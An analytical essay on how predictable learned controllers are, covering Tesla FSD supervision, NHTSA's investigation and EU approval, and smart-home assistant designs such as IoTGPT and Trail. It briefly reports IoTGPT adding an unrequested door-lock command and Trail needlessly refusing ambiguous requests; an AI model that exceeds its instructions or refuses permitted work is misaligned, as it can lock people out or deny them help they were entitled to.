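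Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Suppose "heater off" has worked for a year, and then an update makes the command turn off only the heater's display. If the heater starts a fire, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the heater was safe when sold.

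The directive's test is what the public at large may expect. It does not protect a user's mental model as such, so a private workaround, such as saying "desk lamp" to get the floor lamp, would carry little weight. Compensation covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not the annoyance of relearning a light. The injured person also has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, which may be hard for someone who never knew that the software had changed. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Records of which version was running, and of how the previous version responded to the same command, could be decisive evidence.

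## Supervising a car that drives by a learned model

A driver whose car does something unexpected may have only a second or two to correct it, whereas a household can try another phrase when an update breaks a familiar voice command. Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, set a destination, and the car then steers, accelerates, brakes, chooses lanes and handles intersections. The industry classes FSD as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible for what the car does. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on the move away from rule-based driving, adds that the driver has to "understand what the car is doing" and be ready to take control instantly.

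### The seconds available

A supervising driver predicts the car's next move, notices if it does something else, decides whether to intervene, and if so brakes or steers. People driving by hand skip most of this because they know what they are about to do. With FSD, a driver who expects a manoeuvre can check for danger before it begins, but one who doesn't can start checking only once it is under way.

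If a car waiting at a red light, five metres from the nearest lane of crossing traffic, pulls away by mistake and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will reach that lane in about 2.2 seconds. The driver has to feel the car move, check that the light is still red, and brake. With firm braking, the car stops two metres short of the lane if the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, but about 30 centimetres inside it if the driver reacts after two seconds.

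A driver who had expected the mistake could easily save that half second. Airline pilots who lost track of which mode the autopilot was in usually had more time to recover than a driver does, except near the ground.

### From lane keeping to a learned path

Older driving aids gave drivers less to predict. A simple lane-keeping system finds the painted lines and steers by a rule such as

steering correction = *a* × (distance from lane centre) + *b* × (angle to the lane),

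where engineers choose *a* and *b*. The software that finds the lines may be a trained network, but the steering follows a written rule. Drivers can learn that the system works where the lines are clear and struggles where they fade. They also know that it will never decide to turn left.

FSD's neural network takes in images from eight cameras and imitates examples of good human driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dossier for European regulators, describes the car's trajectory as "a continuous probabilistic optimization". One plausible reading is that the software compares many possible paths and picks the best, rather than choosing at random. If waiting and going score almost equally, a shadow or another car's position could determine which one it picks. Even if the same images always produce the same path, the car could act differently each time it approaches an intersection, because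 the images are never exactly the same.

Tesla lists predictability among the qualities that the network acquires by imitating people. The idea is reasonable, since drivers predict each other without knowing how anyone else's brain works. But imitation helps only if the car's mistakes also resemble human ones. The range of things FSD can do also makes it harder to predict, and would do so even if engineers had written all its rules by hand.

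### The American investigation

On 7 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. That is about one report for every 50,000 vehicles, but this rate is a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law, because most drivers who catch a mistake in time probably don't report it.

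The most common reports involved cars driving through red lights or into lanes for oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases were crashes, four of them with injuries. In some incidents, the car apparently stopped completely at the light before driving on, which gave the driver good reason to relax just before they needed to intervene.

Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Only people who drove through Joppa regularly could have learned to expect the fault.

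Drivers are responsible for supervising FSD, so NHTSA is asking in particular whether some manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". If the car crosses into an oncoming lane with almost no notice, even an attentive driver may be unable to stop it. Some of the complaints alleged that FSD gave no warning.

By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include the car's planned movements, whether it showed them to the driver, and when the driver braked or steered. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. In the letter, the alleged defect includes both the violations and inadequate warning of what the car is about to do.

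Tesla asked for more time, and in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to an NHTSA extension notice (2026). In March, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for answering questions about its tests and software changes to 13 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation or advanced it to the next stage, an engineering analysis. In March 2026, NHTSA advanced to that stage a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, after nine reported crashes, one fatal (NHTSA).

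Drivers have reported similar failures in newer software. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relays a driver's report that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described federal filings on three fatal crashes in which Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driving aid, was reportedly on. Redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn about these crashes, including whether the drivers had any warning.

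### How owners learn what the car will do

Interviews with owners give a better picture of ordinary supervision. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users, 82% of whom had both Autopilot and what Tesla then called FSD Beta. They recruited participants through online forums, and 91% were men. Tesla did not move city driving to a single end-to-end network until 2024, so the faults these drivers described belong to an earlier system, but their ways of coping are still relevant.

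One driver tested each new release on the same sections of road. If the car repeatedly did "something really bad" on one section, the driver stopped using FSD there until the next update. Another driver treated each release as deterministic and saw little reason to repeat a drive without an update, because "I'm not gonna get a different result". Others preferred to drive unfamiliar roads themselves until they had learned what to expect there.

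Drivers often took over before they knew whether the car would make a mistake. One driver said of a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic that they were "just not willing to find out" how the car would handle it. Taking over early is prudent, but a driver who always does so at that turn never learns whether it was necessary, and so misses evidence that would correct their mental model of the car. Nordhoff and De Winter acknowledge that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary.

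Intervening can also be the wrong choice. In the 2023 study, one driver said that needless wiggles in the lane made them anxious, because the car might have been avoiding a cat they hadn't seen. A participant in a later study described FSD swerving away from a car that had run a red light. Instantly correcting that swerve might have caused a crash.

The later study, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), drew on interviews with 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. Fifteen reported using FSD at least 90% of the time. The sample is small and leans towards enthusiasts. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because new software releases would have made later interviews hard to compare with earlier ones.

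One participant had been through certain intersections "a hundred times" with FSD. The car drove the same way about 98 times, then "out of the blue" did something different. If each pass has an independent 2% chance of a surprise, someone who drives through twice a day would see one about every 25 days, and a driver who tries a new release there five times has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Testing on familiar roads therefore works well for finding a fault that recurs in one place, as in Joppa, but will usually miss sporadic ones.

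Updates made some of this experience obsolete. One driver said they had to "restart each trust again" by relearning what the car could and couldn't do. Tesla could reduce this work by measuring which familiar manoeuvres a release changes, much as researchers measure compatibility between versions of a voice assistant.

Experience made supervision easier. One driver said takeovers were frightening at first but became less so after a few, and several used FSD only in places where they trusted it. But one participant said that watching both the traffic and the car still felt like "almost 2 sets of drivers". Participants said they received little formal instruction from Tesla and learned from YouTube, other owners, and trial and error.

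### Rules written for deterministic systems

In Europe, a manufacturer normally has to get a new driving system approved before selling it. UN Regulation 171 sets the technical requirements for systems that control both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Tesla argues that FSD's learned trajectory makes it "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The company also objects to the regulation's limits on what the car may do and under what conditions. It asked for five exemptions, which would allow FSD to:

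- start manoeuvres on highways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided the car can monitor the driver visually;
- do the same on other roads;
- start a manoeuvre even if the car has detected that the driver is inattentive or has just issued a warning;
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration;
- sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

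A car that ran entirely on written rules would need these same exemptions, including permission to change lanes while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A learned system can also obey fixed limits, and drivers can learn those limits without understanding the network. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November 2026 the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's request to cut the amount by which FSD may exceed European speed limits from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the car's maximum fell from 150 km/h to 110 km/h.

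Tesla has a stronger case on proof. No inspector can read a neural network and find the rule that makes it stop at a red light, so regulators have to rely more on road tests and driving records, which can miss rare mistakes.

The third exemption is the most relevant to surprise, because it lets the car begin a manoeuvre when the driver is least ready to catch a mistake. Tesla supports it with data on 513 million lane changes in North America, presenting the low rates of driver-monitoring alerts as evidence that drivers were attentive. The system had still issued a warning in the seven seconds before about 13 million of those lane changes (2.5%), and had asked the driver to look at the road before about 3 million (0.6%).

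### The Dutch approval and the European vote

The Netherlands authorised FSD on 10 April 2026, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows technology that conflicts with existing requirements. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom, the manufacturer must show that the new technology is at least as safe as technology that meets those requirements.

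RDW stresses that FSD does not make a car self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must be able to take over immediately, and sensors check that their eyes are on the road. RDW also warns that the American and European versions are not comparable. A Dutch owner who learns from American YouTube videos may therefore be learning about a different system.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, reports that RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and checked Tesla's data. By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars equipped with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres without what RDW called "relevant incidents". That is an encouraging start, but it averages only 600 kilometres per car. Even with no incidents in 24 million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, at 95%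 confidence. RDW has asked for monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones.

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval individually, and several have. Approval across the whole EU requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. When the responsible committee discussed FSD in May, Nordic officials questioned its speeding, its safety in winter and its name. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval in October. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting countries to 12, according to Prior (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*.

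The committee may hold its first vote on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that has criticised the approval. A vote in favour would also affect other manufacturers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* says the European Commission would then have to propose amendments to Regulation 171 itself.

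### Whether fewer crashes answer the objection

Tesla's main reply to critics is that cars using FSD crash less. Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles of FSD driving in 2025 and compares the major collision rate on those miles with that of manually driven Teslas. The table shows how much lower the rate was with FSD on non-highway roads.

| Road type | Compared with manual driving with active safety features | Compared with manual driving without them |
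|---|---|---|
| Arterial (main) roads | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local access roads | 40% lower | 71% lower |

The first comparison is fairer, because features such as automatic emergency braking can prevent crashes without FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or the complexity of the driving. It describes the results as associations, not estimates of what FSD caused.

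The interviews suggest that at least some of this bias favours FSD. Drivers reported switching it off in bad weather, in heavy traffic and on roads it handled badly, so they drove many of the harder miles manually. This could explain part of the gap, though the interviews can't show how much. Tesla's evidence is also disputed. ETSC cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW replies that it verified the data it used and did not rely on Tesla's figures alone.

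Even if the crash figures are right, they measure the car and its driver together. Tesla makes this point itself, arguing that FSD's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" because the driver can take over. For crashes that begin with a mistake by the car,

crashes per mile = dangerous surprises per mile × share the driver fails to catch.

As an invented example, suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 1,000 of them, causing one crash per million miles. After an update, the car makes only one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown less watchful and misses one in 200. Crashes fall to one per 2 million miles, even though the driver is now five times as likely to miss any given mistake.

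That would still be a real gain, and it would be hard to justify withholding it just because the car was harder to predict. People with the iLet insulin pump accepted a similar trade when they gave up predicting their doses in return for steadier blood sugar. But FSD's approval depends on the driver being able to supervise it. If the car sometimes acts too suddenly for anyone to stop it, the driver is responsible for mistakes they could not have prevented, and a low average crash rate does not change that. This objection would be much weaker if Tesla took responsibility for the driving, because the person in the car would no longer need to predict each manoeuvre.

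ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks for independent evidence that the system improves safety and does not introduce new risks. Average crash rates can help show whether it improves safety, but identifying new risks requires looking at individual failures and how much time drivers had to respond. NHTSA has asked Tesla for this information.

### Whether surprises keep drivers attentive

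Occasional surprises might make supervision safer by reminding drivers that the car can fail. In interviews by Mukherjee and colleagues, one person reported feeling "more alert" after an unexpected manoeuvre, and the driver whose car behaved differently after 98 ordinary passes said they never fully trusted it.

The effect does not seem to last. The driver who became more alert also said that during extended use "you could zone out". Another driver reported falling asleep on the highway and almost missing a few seconds of driving. These are only two drivers, but both knew that FSD could make mistakes.

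Tesla reports that drivers using FSD on highways had 67% fewer fatigue events than those driving manually with active safety features. However, some of the drivers Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed turned FSD Beta off when they were tired, because supervising it took too much effort. If many owners still do this, the manual group will include more tired drivers, and FSD will look better for reasons unrelated to its effect on attention. Tesla also found that more than 90% of drivers in its European tests looked at a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed a lane line. Those drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles and had more reason to watch closely than ordinary owners do.

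After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The number alone does not show whether FSD was driving or how common sleeping at the wheel is.

Drivers are also likely to become less wary as the software improves. At two exceptions per 100 passes, a driver who used the same intersection twice a day would see one about once a month. At two per 10,000, the driver would see one about once every seven years. Most owners would then never have seen the car fail there. Driver monitoring can partly make up for this by checking where people are looking, but a driver can watch the road attentively and still not know that the car is about to pull away. The car would also have to show its next move early enough for the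 driver to stop it.

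## Keeping routine commands on a fixed path

Households give many of the same commands every day, whereas a car's software has to steer using camera images that are never quite the same twice. Designers can put these repeated commands on a fixed path, where written rules, rather than a learned model, determine the action. Where that is too restrictive, they can let a model choose but limit its choices. The table lists five ways to do this, from tightest to loosest.

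| Design | What the model still decides | What stays predictable | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules first, model as fallback | Commands that fit no rule | Commands that fit a rule | Free wording, for those commands |
| Model writes an automation once | The draft that the user approves | Every later run | Adjustment to anything the rule leaves out |
| Reuse of stored commands | New requests | The instructions for familiar requests | A fresh interpretation each time |
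| Choice from a list of valid actions | Which action to pick | Nothing outside the list can happen | Unlisted actions, and some requests the software refuses |
| Rule-based check on each action | Anything the rules allow | The outer limits | Some actions the user did want |

### Rules first

Home Assistant's built-in assistant, Assist, matches commands against templates such as "turn on the {name}" and "turn off lights in the {area}" (Home Assistant, *Voice Chapter 11*, 2025). If a household adds a language model, Home Assistant still tries the templates first by default. "Turn on the kitchen light" fits a template, but "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" doesn't, so it goes to the model.

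As a hypothetical example, suppose the model carries out 96% of commands correctly, and the rules correctly carry out 99.9% of the commands that fit them. A household that sends 20 commands a day to the model would average between five and six failures a week. If 15 of the 20 fit a template and went to the rules instead, the average would fall to about one and a half, with nearly all the failures among the five daily commands still sent to the model.

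Users can also add their own sentences and attach any action to them. A family that has always said "desk lamp" for the floor lamp can make that a rule, and a new language model won't break it as long as the system still checks the rules first.

The drawback of matching commands to templates is that unrecognized phrasings get the reply "Sorry, I couldn't understand that", which Home Assistant calls "dreaded". In September 2025, Home Assistant added a matcher that handles extra words and alternative phrasings better, at first only in English. The matcher is trained on the templates, so the fixed path now includes a small learned component.

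An even stricter design limits which phrases the speech recogniser can transcribe. According to Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025), this lets a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, transcribe a command in under a second. But the recogniser can't handle commands that may contain any word, so users can't add items to a shopping list or name a timer without further setup.

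### Automations that a model writes once

A language model can also write a rule for the user to inspect, and the home then runs the rule without the model. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, built IoTGPT, an assistant that does this on Samsung's SmartThings platform. For a request such as "Turn on the light in the dining room when I open the fridge", it drafts a trigger and an action. It tries the commands in a simulated copy of the home and sends any error messages back to the model for correction. The user can then change the draft before IoTGPT installs it.

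People have good reason to want help setting up automations. Yu and colleagues asked 15 people to set up three, and with the ordinary SmartThings app the hardest took nearly three times as long as the easiest. But the model's drafts need checking. SAGE, an older assistant in the same study, misread some requests for a lasting rule as commands to carry out immediately. Someone who asked for cinema lighting whenever the television came on might find that the lights dimmed that evening but not the next day.

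A draft can also do more than the user asked. Given "If there's no one at home, save energy", IoTGPT turned off the appliances and added a command to lock the door. Yu and colleagues point out that some people would want this. Others might be locked out after stepping into the garden, unless they noticed and removed the extra command during the review.

An approved rule can still surprise the user. The cinema rule will also dim the lights for the morning news, since it depends only on the television. But it will do so every morning, and the user can find the rule and change it. *2026.11* (Nijhof, 2026) describes new Home Assistant tools that let users see what triggered an automation and follow it into any script it called.

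These benefits are weaker if the rule calls a model each time it runs. One of Home Assistant's examples sends a picture of a chicken coop to a model every five minutes and asks how many birds are inside. The software requires the answer to be a number, but it can't ensure that it is right. If the owner added a rule to shut the coop door once all 12 birds were inside, that rule would be fixed but would still depend on the model's count.

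### Reusing stored commands

IoTGPT also stores instructions to reuse for later requests. Its language model splits a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into smaller tasks, like setting the air conditioner and dimming a light, and writes device instructions for each. The software saves these instructions with blanks for values such as the temperature. It stores the user's preferred values separately, under labels like "sleeping".

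The software converts each new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this with the lists for earlier requests. If an earlier request is close enough, the software reuses its saved tasks. Otherwise the model splits the new request into parts, and the software looks for a match for each part. For "Keep the kitchen cool", the software could then reuse the air conditioner instructions from the bedtime request.

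Yu and colleagues tested this on 97 tasks in a simulated home with 26 devices, using four language models. They ran the tasks once to fill the memory, then ran reworded versions. Reuse raised the success rate by up to 18%. With GPT-4o, it also cut the average response time by about a third. A version of IoTGPT that stored only whole requests improved by 1.4% on the second run, compared with 9.9% for the full system, because it often failed to recognise reworded requests.

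The second run is the relevant one for routine commands because it shows how the system handles requests it has already processed. It doesn't show that every phrasing of a request will produce the same result. The model may split a reworded request differently, and the software may match it to the wrong memory. Requests with opposite meanings, such as "make it warmer" and "make it cooler", can look similar when the software compares them, so designers need to test such pairs. Stored mistakes also recur until the user corrects them.

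### Choosing from a list of valid actions

A designer can let a model interpret every command without letting it write the instruction sent to the device. *TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a system, Trail, that does this on a computer in the home. It uses a decision model, a language model that scores a list of options instead of generating text. Trail takes the options from the device registry, so it can work with new devices without retraining.

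For "dim the living room light to 40%", Trail first gives the model a list of rooms. Once the model picks the living room, Trail lists the devices there, and then the operations the chosen light supports. A home with ten rooms, five devices per room and four operations per device has 200 possible operations, but the model compares only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 options. Ordinary code then takes the number 40 from the user's words. Code also calculates relative changes, so "2 degrees cooler" at 21°C becomes 19°C.

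The model can't call a device that doesn't exist, but it can still pick the wrong one. Trail therefore adds "none" to each list of rooms, devices and operations, and calculates its confidence in the whole path:

*c* = *p*(room) × *p*(device, given the room) × *p*(operation, given the room and device)

Any probability the model gives to "none" lowers *c*. Trail follows the best real option at each step, even if "none" scores higher. At the end, it refuses to act if *c* is below a threshold. Refusing because of low confidence is called abstention.

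Suppose the model gives the living room a probability of 0.95, the light 0.90 and the brightness operation 0.92. Then

*c* = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.79.

With a threshold of 0.80, Trail would refuse this command even though the model was at least 90% confident at every step. The researchers used a threshold of 0.27, which they chose using a separate set of requests. At that level, Trail would act even if the model gave its choice a probability of only 65% at each of the three steps, since 0.65³ is about 0.275.

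The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let *R* be the cost to the user of a refusal and *W* the cost of a wrong action. If *c* is the true chance of being right, acting has an average cost of (1 − *c*)*W*, so it is better than refusing only when

*c* > 1 − *R*/*W*.

The threshold should be 0.5 if lighting the wrong lamp is twice as bad as a refusal, and 0.99 if unlocking the wrong door is 100 times as bad. A threshold of 0.27 makes sense only if a wrong action is about 1.4 times as bad as a refusal, so it is far too low for a lock. Trail uses the same threshold for every device, but a designer could set a different one for each.

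### How well Trail worked

Masood and colleagues compared Trail with several other systems in simulated homes based on those in *HomeBench*. The strongest of these overall was Qwen3.5-4B, which they had trained to write device commands directly, using about 22,000 requests. Trail's decision model is built on the same language model, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of choosing from lists. They counted a request as correct only if every action and refusal in it was right.

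| Test | Trail | Trained Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Robustness to changes in the home or wording | 85.3% | 69.8% |
| Requests that depend on memory | 75.6% | 42.5% |

On ordinary requests, Trail scored within 4 points of the best system. These requests used the same homes and sentence patterns as the training data, which favoured a model that had learned to turn familiar sentences directly into commands. When the researchers changed the homes or the wording, the trained Qwen model's score fell by about 20 points, while Trail's fell by less than one.

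Trail's largest gains on the robustness test came from its written rules and its refusals. When the answer depended on a device's current setting, Trail got 99.5% right and the trained Qwen model 47%, because Trail leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code. When the home's records lacked the information needed to act, Trail correctly refused 88.5% of the time and the Qwen model 24.5%. In entirely new homes, the two were almost equal, at 68.5% and 67%. Trail did slightly worse than the Qwen model when the only change was a larger home or a different way of listing its devices.

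Trail's success still depended heavily on wording. It handled 99.4% of the original *HomeBench* requests, which nearly always name the room, device, operation and value. The figure fell to 88.5% when the researchers made the requests more conversational, 81.7% when the user left out the device, and 70.3% when the user stated only a goal, for example by complaining that a room was too bright. People can therefore save fully specified requests for when a mistake would matter.

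Trail stores preferences and names as separate records instead of giving the model the whole conversation. If a user has named the hallway light "the front light", Trail looks up the name and the model chooses only the operation. If the user says "turn it off", the model chooses among devices used in the last three turns. A value in the current request always overrides a saved preference. The trained Qwen model, which received the full conversation history, got only 42.5% of these requests right. Software could also list explicit records for the user and delete them individually, which makes this kind of hidden mode easier to manage.

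Trail was also faster than the trained Qwen model, typically responding in 0.17 seconds rather than 0.53. Trail always takes the highest-scoring option, so repeating a command in an unchanged home should give the same result. Adding a device could change the result. With a second kitchen light, for example, the model may divide its probability between the two lights, and a command that used to work may fall below the threshold.

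### When a valid action is still a surprise

In one of Masood and colleagues' examples, the thermostat is at 21°C and the user asks to "make it a bit warmer". The expected setting is 22°C, but Trail set the thermostat to 26°C. The thermostat accepts 16 to 30°C, so this was a valid action on the right device.

A higher threshold would not have prevented this, because Trail's confidence score covers the room, device and operation but not the temperature. If the user gives no number, the model first picks from values spaced evenly across the thermostat's range and then narrows its choice. A designer could instead write a rule that "a bit" means one degree. The rule wouldn't suit everyone, but users would know how much the temperature setting would change.

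Refusals can be annoying even when the test counts them as correct. In another example, a home has one light in the living room and one on the balcony, and the user says "turn off the light". Trail refuses because the user could mean either. Someone sitting in the living room might reasonably think it was obvious which light they meant. In a similar case, Home Assistant uses the speaker's location, so "set fans to 50%" applies to the fans in the speaker's room.

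Masood and colleagues' accuracy figures don't measure how irritating Trail would be, because they count a needless refusal and a wrong action as the same error. About 43% of the requests in the original ordinary test set were for a single device or feature that the home didn't have. Real households probably make such requests much less often, so they would benefit less from Trail's ability to refuse them.

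Asking a question would often be better than refusing. Trail has a separate probability for each step, so it could ask "Which light?" when only the device is in doubt. It already asks when a saved name could mean several devices. But if users have to answer a question every time they want a light, they will soon prefer the switch.

### Checks that block an action

The loosest design lets the model propose anything but checks each proposal against rules before it reaches a device. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* does this with a three-step checker. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026), a review of home systems, describes other kinds of check. HearthNet gives software a time-limited permit to control devices and rejects commands without a valid one. Zhou recommends letting an assistant control lights automatically but requiring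 more confirmation for door locks.

Such rules limit the damage a model can do without restricting how people speak. For example, a rule that the heating can't go above 24°C unless the user names a higher temperature would have stopped Trail from choosing 26°C. As with the cap on Tesla's speed, users can learn the limit without understanding the model. But such rules can't prevent a permitted action that the user didn't mean, such as turning off the wrong light.

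The result also depends on what happens after a check fails. In *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026), the software prompts the model to correct an invalid action while keeping its original intention. This can rescue a command with a misspelt device name, but it can also hide a misunderstanding. Given "set the balcony light to 150%", one of the small models in Masood and colleagues' examples returned 100%. That may be what the user wanted, but a refusal would have shown them the limit.

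A rule may also add a mode, in which the same command has a different result. If the front door won't unlock by voice after 11 p.m., a command that works at 10:55 fails at 11:05. The assistant needs to tell the user which rule blocked the command, or they may think it misheard them and keep trying.

The check itself can be a learned model. Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026) describes a feature that Home Assistant began testing in December. When a speaker detects a possible wake word, the phrase that starts it listening, a larger model checks the recording. If the larger model doesn't detect the phrase, nothing happens, which should stop sound from the television from turning on the lights. The larger model may block a real command, but it can't start an action on its own.

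### The hidden boundary between rules and model

Combining rules with a model creates a boundary that users can't see. "Turn on the kitchen light" and "It's dark in the kitchen" may sound like the same request to the speaker, but Home Assistant handles the first with rules and the second with the model. The assistant therefore has two hidden modes, and users who think of it as a single system can become confused about which one it is in.

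Even using the exact words may not keep a command on the fixed path. In June 2026, a Home Assistant user reported in the forum thread *Having trouble setting timers vie Voice PE recently* that kitchen timers had worked reliably for months but had recently become much worse. The user's log shows that the software correctly transcribed "Set the timer for six minutes" and that the option to try the rules first was on. Assist can handle timers without a model, but the command still went to the language model, which replied more than seven seconds later that it couldn't set timers. The user had not changed the voice settings, and the thread doesn't establish the cause.

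In another thread, *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*, a user asked Assist for the attic temperature. Assist answered correctly at once without a language model connected, but took 30 seconds and gave a wrong answer with one connected and the rules-first option on. Another user explained that Home Assistant deliberately leaves such status questions to the model when one is connected. The first user had understood the option to mean that the rules would handle anything they could, and eventually went back to using Assist without a model.

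A command's route can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. A user in *“Prefer handling commands locally” during continued conversation* found that the rules handled a command at the start of a conversation but not in the middle of one with the model. The model couldn't carry out the command because it had no permission to control devices.

Early versions of the option also caused trouble with follow-up requests. In December 2024, a user in the forum thread *2024.12* (2024) asked the assistant to turn on the kitchen light, and the rules handled the request. The user then asked it to turn off the light it had turned on earlier. That request went to ChatGPT, which had no record of the first one and might have turned off a different light. By September 2025, Home Assistant was sharing recent commands with the model.

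These few reports from hobbyists show how hard it is to diagnose a command that takes an unexpected route, though not how often this happens. The user in *Voice Pipeline, command isn't processed locally* had to remove the language model and try again to confirm that the rules could handle a command. Most people would probably just decide that the assistant was unreliable.

The boundary is even harder to learn when a model sets it. In Lim and colleagues' system, a language model classes each command as direct, indirect or ambiguous, and the software asks for confirmation only if the command is classed as ambiguous. If the model classes "I'm expecting guests" as indirect, the system may act without asking. For risky actions such as unlocking a door, designers can avoid relying on this judgement by requiring confirmation however the command is classed.

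Home Assistant users may be able to tell from the reply which route a command took. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* explains that people can make their language model talk like Super Mario, but that replies from the rules will not have this personality. A plain, quick reply therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the rules handled the command, and it comes only after the action.

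Home Assistant also lets users choose the route beforehand. Since October 2025, its speakers have supported two wake words, each with its own assistant. A household can use "Okay Nabu" for an assistant that runs only on rules and "Hey Jarvis" for one with a language model. People have to remember which is which, and the rules-only assistant will reject some requests that the other could handle. But when it does, they know that their words didn't fit a rule, and they can rephrase the command or try the other assistant.

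## Showing the user what the device is about to do

Restricting a learned controller makes it easier to predict, but the household loses some of the flexibility it wanted. Designers can instead leave the controller unrestricted and help the user predict it. The device can announce an action before taking it, ask for approval, or show which mode or software version is active. The maker can also teach people about the device before they use it.

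Some studies of these measures asked people what a device would do next and counted their mistakes. Others asked only whether people trusted or liked the device, which is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what it will do.

### Previewing an action

A preview shows users the device's next action, so they don't have to predict it from their own mental model. If that model is wrong, they can find out before the mistake causes any harm.

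*AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne et al., 2021) applied this idea to new versions of driving software. The owner drives by hand while a copy of the new software runs in the background, and a screen shows what the software would do if it were in control. In a small survey for the paper, 77% of respondents said they would prefer to have such a tool before buying or installing the software, though this doesn't show that previews work.

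In a test of the idea, ten people watched three-minute videos from a driving simulator. Five saw the software drive. The other five saw a car that was supposedly under manual control, with arrows showing when the software would have changed lanes. Everyone then watched eight five-second scenes and marked when they thought the software would change lanes. The group that had seen the arrows was off by 1.00 seconds on average, and the group that had seen the software drive was off by 1.51 seconds.

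This is a small gain in a tiny study. If the lane changes were spread evenly across the five seconds, someone who always answered "halfway through" would be off by only 1.25 seconds on average, so the group that watched the software drive may have learned almost nothing about its timing.

The preview group was also slightly less confident, and none of its members wanted to install the software, while two of the other five participants did. The researchers regard this as a weakness of the preview. But they had designed the software to change lanes aggressively, so reluctance to install it could mean that the preview worked.

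A companion paper, *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021), added warnings of possible collisions. It also had ten participants, and its average confidence-weighted errors match the first paper's to two decimal places, so it may not be an independent test.

*FORTNIoT* (Coppers et al., 2020) provides the best evidence for previews in the home. The software uses forecasts of outside events, such as when a parent will come home, to predict which of the home's rules will run. It then shows the user which devices will change, when and why. Half of the 42 participants saw these predictions. The other half saw the same forecasts and a list of the rules, and had to work out the device changes themselves. Across four simulated homes, the preview group missed 7 of 483 device changes and the other group missed 118.

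In one home, the front door unlocked when the father left. His departure triggered a rule that unlocked the door if anyone was home, and the mother still was. Twenty of the 21 people with the preview noticed the door unlocking, but only two of the 21 without it did. Even with the preview, only 11 could explain why.

People in the preview group could read most of the answers off the screen, so the study doesn't show that they learned to predict the home's behavior without help. That may not matter if the preview is always available. But the software could calculate the consequences exactly because these homes ran on written rules, and a language model has no such list of rules to calculate from.

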